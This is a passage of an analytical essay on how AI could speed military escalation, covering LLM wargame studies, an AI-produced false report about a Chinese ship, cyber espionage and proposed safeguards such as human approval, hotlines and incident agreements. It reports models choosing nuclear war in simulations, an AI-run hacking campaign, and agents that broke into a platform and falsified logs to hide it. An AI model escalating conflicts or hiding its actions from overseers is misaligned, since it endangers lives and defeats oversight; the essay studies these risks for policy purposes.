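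These explanations are compatible, since training may give a model a tendency to treat a crisis as a contest of resolve, and an instruction to win may bring that tendency out. Elbaum and Panter's results fit this account because a few words about de-escalation weakened the tendency. Differences between models in the same game suggest that disposition matters too. In the scenario with an apparently imminent attack, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn, while Claude opened another game by returning its forces to their starting positions because it judged the intelligence unreliable.

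None of these studies changed how quickly a model had to act while keeping everything else the same. They come closer to measuring how much each reply escalates than how quickly replies follow one another. They support the worry that automated advisers could escalate more than their owners want, but they provide almost no evidence that speed is the reason. The evidence on speed consists mainly of a market crash and a wargame with hypothetical machines.

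League and Dawson propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, while varying whether it has a set goal and whether it picks its moves from a list. Researchers could also test speed directly by limiting how much the model may write before it acts in some runs. With 400 runs divided evenly among the eight combinations, each of the three comparisons would have 200 runs on each side, enough to detect a rise in nuclear use from 30% to 45% nearly nine times out of ten.

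The answer might hold only for the model they tested. Under Hegseth's 30-day target, American forces would replace their models often, and a new one may respond to the same crisis quite differently. If Aldia's army installs a new model a month before the drone falls in the valley, its generals may not know whether the software will advise a reply weaker or stronger than Brevan's last move. Brevan's generals, who may have studied the old model carefully, will still be preparing to face that one.

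## Whether fast counterterrorism, counter-espionage and cyber defence can start a war

In these simulations, language models play or advise heads of government. In real life, security services make many fast decisions at much lower levels as they hunt terrorists, catch spies and keep intruders out of computer networks. They work in peacetime as well as in war, often in secret and often on another state's territory. Their mistakes can start disputes between governments that were not in a crisis.

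### How security work becomes a conflict between states

A government may answer a terrorist attack by going to war with the state it blames. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary's investigator, Friedrich von Wiesner, reported two weeks later that individual Serbian officials had helped the plotters, but that there was no evidence the Serbian government had directed them. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia anyway, on 28 July. Hasty attribution, or deciding too quickly who was behind an attack, can be dangerous, but Austria-Hungary's leaders had time to investigate and disregarded the findings.

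A service may also pick the wrong target. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target, thinking it was the office of a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have flagged the embassy still had its old address. An intelligence officer who doubted the location told colleagues before the strike, but nobody stopped it. Crowds stoned the American embassy in Beijing, but China did not respond with force.

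A state can also mistake spying for preparation for an attack. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) lists cyber intrusions meant only for reconnaissance among the acts that a rival may misread this way.

AI can speed up counterterrorism, counter-espionage and cyber defence. Software may trace a phone or match a face in hours, where analysts would have needed weeks. Whether that makes war more likely depends on what people would have done with the extra time.

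### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported this for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

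Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarizes their account in detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Officers read it as they would any other report and began to plan an interception. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot was wrong, and called the operation off.

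According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026), all four sources said that the military moved to intercept the ship, but only two described armed personnel preparing to board and only two said that aircraft were already in the air. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN, which could not find out what the ship was actually carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, neither the ship's name nor the exact date is public.

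It is also unclear who found the mistake. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits more experienced analysts, while most other summaries mention only officials. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that it is not known how the error came to light. Three Democratic senators have asked inspectors general to investigate this case and the strike on Minab. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

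### An error that travelled fast, and a check that worked

The episode supports the argument about speed in one important way. AI made a mistake about the cargo and wrote it up in a format that officers associate with careful work, so they had less reason to doubt it. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and used to be an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see what it is based on. One source told CNN that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster," and veteran officials said it also puts analysts under pressure to publish quickly.

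The same facts also fit a more reassuring account. People decided to intercept the ship and stopped the operation before anyone boarded. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* concludes that the error was merely a misuse of resources, since someone caught it in time.

The check worked, but a single success, like the peaceful end of the Cuban Missile Crisis, is weak evidence of how reliable such checks are. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in an operation, so this check may have depended on one person's suspicion. One source said similar errors had occurred elsewhere. If officers had missed one of these errors, the public might have heard only about an ordinary raid.

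The slowness of the physical operation probably helped too. Software can write and circulate a false report within minutes, but a boarding party still has to reach the ship, and a cargo ship covers only about 25 or 30 km in an hour. That gave people time to recheck the report. If it had identified a missile launcher beneath an armed aircraft already overhead, they might have had almost no time to do so.

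### What a boarding might have led to

One anonymous source told CNN that the mistake "almost started a war", but past incidents suggest that this overstates the danger.

American intelligence had been wrong about a Chinese cargo before, without using AI. In July 1993 the United States accused the container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it, and it waited in international waters for weeks while the two governments argued. Saudi officials then inspected it in Dammam, with American advisers present, and found none of the chemicals. China demanded an apology and the United States refused, but the dispute did not escalate further.

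During the 2026 war, American forces seized an Iranian-flagged cargo ship, the *Touska*, after its crew refused orders to stop. President Trump said the ship carried "a gift from China, perhaps", according to Straight Arrow News' *Trump says ship seized by US had ‘gift from China’ for Iran*. The seizure did not lead to fighting with China either.

A boarding in spring 2026 would therefore most likely have caused a diplomatic crisis. But neither comparison is exact, because the *Touska* was Iranian and the inspectors boarded the *Yinhe* with China's agreement. An armed boarding of a Chinese ship could have escalated if the crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby. Beijing might also have doubted that the United States had acted on a chatbot's mistake, and suspected an excuse to start seizing Chinese trade.

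In 1993 the two governments had weeks to negotiate an inspection that both could accept. An American commander trying to stop nuclear components from reaching their destination has less time, but the ship's speed and route determine how much. AI saved time earlier, when an analyst would otherwise have had to read the manifest and look up the materials.

*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes Chinese analysts who reacted calmly in the state-run Global Times. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, warned against putting speed ahead of verification. They were commenting months later on a boarding that never happened, so their calm is weak evidence of how Beijing would have reacted to a real one.

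### Fifteen days between an attack and a response

India and Pakistan fought after a terrorist attack in 2025. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-administered Kashmir. The next day India suspended the treaty under which the two countries share the waters of the Indus, and alleged "cross-border linkages" to Pakistan, as South Asian Voices recounts. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir.

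India had therefore decided who was responsible within about a day, then waited two weeks to use force. Pakistan called the attack a false flag operation and offered to join a neutral investigation. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) describes the evidence India released as scarce, though most foreign governments accepted India's conclusion because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militant groups. Pervaiz's *One Year After Pahalgam* (2026) says India was quick to attribute the attack to groups based in Pakistan, and *The 12 hours that changed everything* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, says it did so without evidence.

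India had also waited after the two attacks that provoked its previous strikes.

| Attack | Indian response | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uri, 18 September 2016 | Raids across the Line of Control in Kashmir, 29 September | 11 days |
| Pulwama, 14 February 2019 | Air strike at Balakot, 26 February | 12 days |
| Pahalgam, 22 April 2025 | Missile and drone strikes, 7 May | 15 days |

Intelligence software improved greatly over those nine years, but the interval grew slightly. Three cases are too few to show a trend, though they suggest that the interval depended more on politics and military preparation than on the speed of analysis.

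If India had struck within two days of the Pahalgam attack, more people would probably have died. Pakistan expected a strike, and by 1 May officials in Pakistani-administered Kashmir were closing religious schools they feared India might hit. According to the Stimson Center, authorities also tried to reduce the number of people at other likely targets. A faster strike would also have given foreign governments less time to urge restraint, and Indian planners less time to choose sites with no Pakistani soldiers, which was one of the ways India tried to limit the fighting.

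India does not seem to have used the two weeks before its strikes to reconsider who was responsible, so striking sooner would have harmed the attribution less than might be expected. The delay also put India at a military disadvantage, because Pakistan's air defences were ready when the strikes came, and it did not prevent the conflict. Most observers had expected India to respond with force, and the debate in India was about what form the response should take.

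India's army had earlier tried to shorten the interval. After gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, India took about three weeks to mobilise its main forces. By then, the United States had put pressure on both sides, and Pakistan's president had promised to act against militants. Many Indian officers thought they had missed their opportunity because they mobilised too slowly. The army then developed a doctrine known as Cold Start, which South Asian Voices (2025) describes as a plan to capture territory quickly and use it to extract concessions.

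Pakistan responded by building the Nasr, a short-range missile that can carry a small nuclear warhead, and first tested it in 2011. To stop an invasion, such a weapon would have to be near the front, where its commanders might fear losing it before they had permission to fire. Here a plan to move faster led a rival to adopt a more dangerous posture, as Horowitz fears AI will. But the planned speed came from smaller units based closer to the border, not from AI.

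### One round of strikes a day

The fighting in May 2025 lasted about 88 hours. India struck shortly after midnight on 7 May, and within hours Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft. Pakistan claimed six, while the Stimson Center found evidence for up to four. *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research, reports that Pakistan sent drones against military bases in 15 places that night. The next day India attacked Pakistani radars with drones, and Pakistan launched missiles and drones at 36 locations. Both sides used missiles again on 9 and 10 May. On the evening of 10 May, after American diplomacy, the two armies' heads of operations agreed by hotline to a ceasefire.

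That amounts to about one major round a day. Each government had hours to learn what had happened and choose a reply, so the conflict was nothing like a flash war, but it did involve inadvertent escalation. The Stimson Center concludes that both sides tried to limit their moves, but that each was sometimes surprised by the other and probably saw some replies as escalation when the other meant them to be proportionate.

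McClafferty interviewed 30 experts and former officials from India and Pakistan and found that both sides had believed they could control escalation. Neither saw much reason to use nuclear weapons first, and this confidence made them more willing to take risks with conventional weapons. Nur Khan, one of the bases India hit on 10 May, is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. A longer pause between rounds of fighting would help only if one side used it to question whether the other saw such a strike as limited.

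There is little public evidence that AI hurried either government. Saima Afzal argues in *AI Is Raising Nuclear Risks in South Asia* (2026) that fast detection shortened the time for deliberation in 2025 and led to quicker alerts in at least one phase. Afzal gives no source for the claim about alerts, and accepts that political leaders stayed in control. An Indian general, Rajiv Kumar Sahni, said in October 2025 that the army had used AI to combine intelligence and identify targets. If so, AI may have helped India strike accurately, but the two weeks before the strikes show that finding targets was not what delayed India.

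Automation may even have limited the fighting. India's air defences link radars and guns through software that passes on tracks automatically, and they appear to have defeated most of the Pakistani drones. That would have left the Indian government with fewer strikes to avenge.

AI played a much more visible part in confusing the public. Chatbots sometimes made serious mistakes when people asked them to check videos of the conflict. Space War reports that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, identified old footage from Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on Nur Khan. Leaders have better sources than Grok, but misled voters may demand that they take revenge for an attack that did not happen.

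### Spying that looks like preparation for sabotage

A terrorist attack is obvious to everyone, but a government that finds an intruder in its networks may not know whether an attack has begun.

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan applies the security dilemma to hacking. A state that wants the ability to disable a rival's network in wartime usually has to break in long before, because getting access and learning how the system works take time. But a state with purely defensive aims also has reason to break in, since the best way to learn what a rival's hackers are planning is to watch them from inside their own networks. The rival cannot easily tell whether an intruder is preparing an attack or only gathering information, because the same access that lets an intruder copy files may also let it delete them, and an intruder who has only been spying can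 decide to do damage later. The rival therefore tends to assume the worst and may respond with intrusions of its own.

Suppose Brevan's engineers find Aldian software in the network that carries missile warnings. In quiet times, Brevan's ministers think that 1 in 20 such intrusions is groundwork for an attack, but in a crisis they think it is 1 in 3. If spying software and sabotage software look the same, examining the program cannot change either estimate, so the ministers' conclusion depends entirely on how afraid they were before the discovery.

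Sometimes the choice of target reveals the hackers' purpose. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese hackers had been inside the networks of water, energy and transport companies, in some cases for at least five years. Such networks hold few secrets worth stealing, so the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt them in a future conflict. The United States issued public warnings and removed the hackers' software, but did not use force.

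AI could change Buchanan's argument in two ways. If software can break into a network in hours, states have less need to break in years ahead, so rivals may find fewer intrusions in peacetime. But states would then leave more intrusions until a crisis, when the other side is most likely to mistake them for the start of an attack.

### When the same network serves nuclear and conventional forces

This confusion is most dangerous in systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, a problem the physicist James Acton calls entanglement. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), he points out that American early-warning satellites can detect both nuclear missiles headed for the United States and conventional missiles fired at American troops or ships. An enemy in a conventional war would want to disable those satellites so that its missiles could get through. American leaders might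 mistake this for preparation for a nuclear attack.

China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. An intelligence service that breaks into the DF-26's command network to find conventional missiles aimed at American bases would also be inside part of China's nuclear command.

The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider a nuclear response. A spy who accidentally crashed a warning computer could therefore cause a much larger crisis than one who crashed a ministry's email system.

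*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Schneider and two colleagues, reports a wargame that tested how 580 players reacted to this kind of vulnerability. Some teams learned that their nuclear command system might be open to a cyberattack, and some had a cyber weapon to use against the other side's system. Fear of being vulnerable gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, which counts against the simplest version of the argument. Teams with a cyber weapon were more dangerous because they trusted it too much and attacked the other side's nuclear forces more aggressively. Vulnerable teams were also drawn towards automation and delegating launch authority in advance, which would raise the risk of an accidental launch later.

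### Intrusions and replies at machine speed

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that showed how fast intruders can now work. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. By Anthropic's estimate, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six important points in each operation. At its busiest, the system made thousands of requests, often several in a second. Anthropic then took about ten days to map the full extent of the campaign.

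A defender who needs a person's approval for every countermeasure cannot keep up with that pace, so the case for automating cyber defence is strong. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which seven computer systems found and repaired software flaws without human help. The risk of such automation depends on where the software acts. A program that repairs its owner's network, or cuts off an infected machine, has no effect on anyone abroad. It may also calm a crisis, because a government that can shut out an intruder within seconds is under less pressure to retaliate.

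Software that strikes back is far more dangerous. In 2014 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden told Wired magazine that the National Security Agency was working on a program called MonsterMind, which would detect attacks from abroad and could respond automatically. The agency has not confirmed this. Snowden objected that attackers often go through computers in other countries, so an automatic response could hit a hospital in an uninvolved country.

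Investigators already knew that such routes can mislead. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. About three weeks later, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had advised them. An automatic counterattack in the first minute would have hit the provider in the Emirates, and a government eager to strike Iraq could have treated the intrusions as another reason to attack.

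Faster software would not necessarily have found the teenagers within that minute, because the investigators needed records from several companies and court orders to get some of them. AI can help compare the code and habits of known groups, but a skilled intruder can imitate another group.

### Why hacking has seldom led to armed retaliation

States have attacked and spied on each other's networks for decades and have almost never responded with armed force. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014) and found that only 20 had used cyberattacks against each other between 2001 and 2011. Those attacks were mostly mild.

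Even serious attacks have led to limited responses. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Iranian hackers later disrupted the websites of American banks. After Russia interfered in the 2016 American election, the United States expelled diplomats and imposed sanctions. Cyber operations can also replace strikes, as they did when the United States responded to Iran's shooting down of its Global Hawk drone in 2019.

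The best-known exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. Israel said it had defeated their cyberattack before the strike. The hacking did not start the fighting, because Israel and armed groups in Gaza were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend.

Public opinion may contribute to this restraint. In a survey experiment that Sarah Kreps and Schneider published in 2019, Americans were less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack than after other kinds of attack that did the same damage. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan attribute restraint more to the nature of cyberattacks. These attacks take a long time to prepare, their effects are uncertain and often temporary, and a state may have no suitable one ready when it wants to retaliate. Because they are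 usually secret, the victim can also ignore them without looking weak.

This is stronger evidence than the record on nuclear alarms, because there have been far more cyber operations and war was rarely averted only at the last minute. It suggests that ordinary espionage or data theft is unlikely to start a war. But no publicly known attack has disabled a nuclear power's command system during a crisis, so the record offers no evidence of how a government would respond to one.

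AI could also weaken some of the conditions behind this restraint. If software can prepare an attack in hours, states will more often have one ready to use in reply. Automatic counterattacks would make it harder to ignore an intrusion. If Brevan finds Aldian spies in its network today, its ministers can meet privately and decide to say nothing. They could not do that if Brevan's software had already shut down an Aldian power station in response, because they would have to explain the shutdown.

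## Proposed safeguards and how far each has got

Brevan's ministers could still choose to say nothing if their software needed an officer's approval before shutting down an Aldian power station. A government can adopt a rule like that on its own. Governments have made less progress on safeguards that need a rival's agreement.

### Requiring a person to approve

Human approval mainly protects against a flash war, because it puts a decision between one strike and the next. It also helps against false alarms if the officer giving approval has enough time and information to question the machine's warning.

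Some weapons have to fire too quickly for a person to approve each shot. Scharre's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, in Harvard International Review, gives the example of systems that protect armoured vehicles by shooting down incoming rockets. A person only supervises these systems and can switch them off. Exempting them from a requirement for human approval adds little risk because they have a short range and hit only what is already flying at them. It is harder to say whether a swarm is defending itself when it fires at an aircraft that might be about to launch a missile.

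An officer's approval may also mean very little if it is rushed. If 20 officers share 1,000 recommendations an hour, each officer has 72 seconds per recommendation. With a minimum of five minutes per recommendation, the same officers could approve at most 240 an hour, and the army would need about 84 on duty to review all 1,000. The rule would therefore reduce the army's military advantage, because it works by slowing the army down or making it employ more people.

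More time alone won't help officers who trust the software too much. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. His own research with Lauren Kahn found that people who knew only a little about AI tended to be overconfident in it, so he recommends training. An army could also test its officers by slipping false targets into their work, as airports test baggage screeners by sometimes showing them an image of a weapon that isn't in the bag. If officers approved 40 of 50 false targets, the army would know that requiring their approval did little to prevent mistakes.

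American policy does not require a person to approve every strike. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify how much is appropriate. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress had passed neither by late November, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). Hegseth announced in September that he would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

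### Limits on place, time and force

A government can instead let some weapons fire on their own but limit how far a mistake can spread. If an Aldian drone flies at 100 km/h and may act alone for 30 minutes, it can reach targets up to 50 km away. If Aldia also confines it to a strip 5 km wide along the valley, it can't hit the radar behind Brevan's lines, whatever target its software selects. Aldia could also limit data links so that drones can't call in ground batteries without an officer's approval.

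The case for such limits rests mostly on common sense, because nobody has compared battles with and without them. Armies already mark out areas where their own guns may not fire, to protect their troops. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to limit how long, where and on what scale autonomous weapons operate. Directive 3000.09 requires such weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask an operator. But an enemy that works out where the permitted area ends can place its launchers just beyond it.

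The same requirement to stop or ask is the closest thing in American policy to an automatic pause. A five-second halt seems to have helped in the 2010 market crash, but drones that stop while the other side keeps fighting may be shot down, so a pause that binds both sides would be safer. In the earlier example, where each force replies with 1.2 times the fire it received, making both stop for approval after five replies would hold the total fire at about 10 times the first volley.

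One side can get part of this benefit by itself. If Brevan keeps replying with 1.2 times the force it receives but Aldia limits itself to 0.8 times, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 0.96, so the exchange slowly dies down. If Aldia replies with half of what it receives, the multiplier is 0.6 and the fight is almost over after a few rounds. Aldia may lose the valley this way, and a rival that knew about the limit could exploit it. No rivals have publicly agreed to build a shared pause into their weapons.

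### Checking what the software produces

A false report can spread through a headquarters, as the one about the Chinese ship did, because it looks like every other report. A source label would show which claims came from software, what sources the software had used, and whether a person had checked the claims against the original documents. For serious operations, a second analyst would have to start again from those documents without seeing the first conclusion.

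Labels matter most when several reports share a hidden origin. If two intelligence reports stem from the same chatbot's mistake, an officer who doesn't know this will treat them as independent evidence, though together they provide no more evidence than one would. Something similar happened before the 2003 Iraq war, when American intelligence circulated nearly 100 reports from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, whose claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories were false.

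A label with only the words "AI helped to write this" will soon be useless, because it will be on almost everything. Checking takes time. The delay matters little for a cargo ship, but a missile launcher may drive away before the check is finished. American intelligence agencies already have rules on describing sources in finished analysis, but military staff still have no single set of rules for verifying AI-made information, as officials told CNN when the ship incident became public.

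Decision-support software needs a different kind of check, because it can give dangerous advice without getting any fact wrong. Researchers have more than halved one model's escalation score by adding a short instruction, so developers who find that a model tends to escalate may be able to reduce that tendency. An army would need about 300 runs in a row without a nuclear strike recommendation to be 95% confident that a model recommends one less than 1% of the time in a given scenario. Testing 76 scenarios this way would take roughly 23,000 runs, far fewer than the 380,000 or so answers that Jensen and colleagues collected for their benchmark.

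The tests should include crises in which the model's own side is losing, since GPT-5.2 was restrained until it faced certain defeat. The army would also have to repeat the tests for each new version, which might take days. That delay is small unless the army wants every new model within 30 days and has a board that can waive tests. A model that passes can still fail against an opponent whose software behaves in ways the testers didn't imagine.

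No public American rule requires AI software to be tested for escalation risk before commanders use it. The closest international development concerns commercial models. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. He did not say that the exchange would cover military software.

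### Forces that can wait

The safeguards above make mistakes less likely. If a country's forces can also survive a first strike, waiting while someone checks for a mistake is less dangerous, so survivable forces are the main remedy for the fear of losing fast. Brevan could move its missiles to submarines, dig tunnels for its mobile launchers, or build a second command post so that one strike couldn't cut off the leadership.

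If Brevan has two submarines at sea, each with an 80% chance of surviving an attack, and Aldia has to find them separately, there is a 96% chance that at least one survives. If there is also a 10% chance that a new tracking method would expose both, the figure falls to about 86%. Using several kinds of protection is therefore safer than relying on many copies of one kind.

Secure forces are expensive. The United States is spending more than $100 billion on 12 new missile submarines. A government that feels safe from nuclear attack may also take more risks with conventional forces, as India and Pakistan did in 2025. And a country gets the full benefit of secure forces only if its rival feels secure too, so Aldia would have to stop trying to find Brevan's submarines, which few navies would want to do.

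Governments can also take weapons off high alert, for instance by storing warheads away from missiles, which gives leaders hours or days to decide instead of minutes. India has sponsored a UN resolution on this since 1998 and repeated its support in October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). But in a crisis, the side that puts its warheads back first has an advantage, so the arrangement could start a race to put them back. This is Schelling's problem of standing down, in reverse.

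Arms control might help with both problems, but it has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no agreed successor (Hilotin, *'No winners in nuclear war'*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

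### Hotlines

A hotline lets a government explain an accident before the other side decides what it meant. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after some messages between their leaders took many hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israel attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. President Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow why. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was joining the war.

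A hotline helps only if governments use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistani officials complained that India had not promptly told them it was an accident, although the two armies had a hotline. Neither failure called for a technical fix. A government may refuse a call because it is angry, doesn't yet know what happened, or thinks being hard to reach makes the other side more careful.

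A hotline can't stop a flash war in progress, because the drones may have fired all their missiles before anyone can place a call, but it can help in the hours afterwards, when the two governments are deciding whether to add artillery.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to create a communication line specifically for AI. After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and China's State Council confirmed it in nearly the same words (both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to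 set up a new AI safety* (2026).

It took more than two years to get that far. When American officials met a Chinese delegation in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese dismissed their worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser at the time of the meeting, told the newspaper that the Chinese tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Both governments became more interested in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could break into computer systems.

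The proposed US-China hotline would address inadvertent escalation fairly directly. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, citing Reuters, reports that each side would tell the other about rogue AI systems and about any action by its own autonomous systems that could look like an attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a rogue AI incident that has already happened, in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs.

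Paul Triolo, a China specialist, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, because it can't share incidents it doesn't know about. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other. If the threshold is too low, officials will get used to ignoring alerts, and if it is too high, the first alert may arrive in the middle of a crisis.

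A message that software acted without orders helps only if the other side believes it. Suppose Aldian software damages Brevan's power grid, and Brevan's ministers think there is a one in three chance that Aldia did it on purpose. Aldia then says that its software acted without orders. A guilty government would say the same thing, so the statement alone should barely change the ministers' estimate. Aldia would be more convincing if it called before Brevan noticed the damage, or if it shut the software down and helped with repairs, because a deliberate attacker would lose something by doing either.

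The channel requires little of each side except giving up some secrecy, because an alert reveals what that side's systems can do and how they fail. The two governments had agreed to the channel, but its most important details were still missing in mid-November. Neither had publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

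### Rules for when drones meet

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the number of incidents between the American and Soviet navies, whereas a hotline deals with an incident after it happens. Scharre and Horowitz both think a similar agreement could work for autonomous systems.

The American and Soviet navies had been harassing each other for years. Their ships cut across each other's paths and aimed guns and searchlights at each other, and their aircraft flew low over the other side's ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying past an American aircraft carrier. Neither side wanted a war over these incidents, but a captain who thought an attack had begun might have fired.

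Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, captains had to stay out of the other navy's formations and keep far enough away to avoid a collision. They could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. They used agreed signals to show what they were about to do, and each navy gave several days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft. When incidents occurred, the navies dealt with them through their attachés, without involving the foreign ministries. Officers from both sides met once a year to review the incidents, often with photographs.

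The agreement had no inspectors or penalties, and it set no minimum distance because the United States didn't want one. It still seems to have worked. Serious incidents became less common, and the two fleets avoided a serious clash in October 1973, when they had about 150 ships between them in the eastern Mediterranean during a war between their allies. The annual meetings continued even after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner in 1983. Some harassment continued too, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain part of the improvement.

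Horowitz's proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement would create a forum in which armed forces share information about where and how they deploy systems that use machine learning. It could build on existing talks between the United States and China about encounters at sea. Accidents would be less likely to escalate because officers on each side would already know each other and something about the other side's systems. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before such a crisis occurs.

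Drones would need more exact rules than captains did, because a captain knows what it means to simulate an attack, while software may need a distance and a speed. If two drones fly towards each other at 100 metres per second each, they close a gap of 1 km in five seconds. Giving an operator a full minute would require a gap of 12 km, which is wider than some disputed valleys. Publishing the distance would also let a rival keep a drone just outside it all day. The agreement could instead require each drone to broadcast a signal when nobody is controlling it, so that the other side gives less weight to a sudden turn. Armies would dislike this because the enemy would learn which drones it could confuse.

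The American experience with China is less encouraging than the one with the Soviet Union. The United States and China agreed on rules for air and sea encounters in 2014, but the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. Such rules work when both sides see close encounters as accident risks, but not when one side uses the encounters to push the other away. As of December 2026, the Autonomous Incidents Agreement remained a proposal.

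### Promises to keep people in charge

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, is broader. Horowitz counts 60 countries that have endorsed it. They promise to test military AI thoroughly, train its users to recognise automation bias, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Most of these measures would make false alarms and unintended strikes less likely. A careful army would take them anyway, so countries give up little military advantage by adopting them. But the declaration isn't binding, nobody checks whether its endorsers keep their promises, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. An early version included human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text left it out.

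When Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was narrower than the agreement described by the Los Angeles Times, which was to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. It rules out a machine that launches by itself, but does not cover software that recognises missiles, ranks the president's options or alerts a minister to an attack. A leader could therefore still go to war over a false alarm without breaking the promise.

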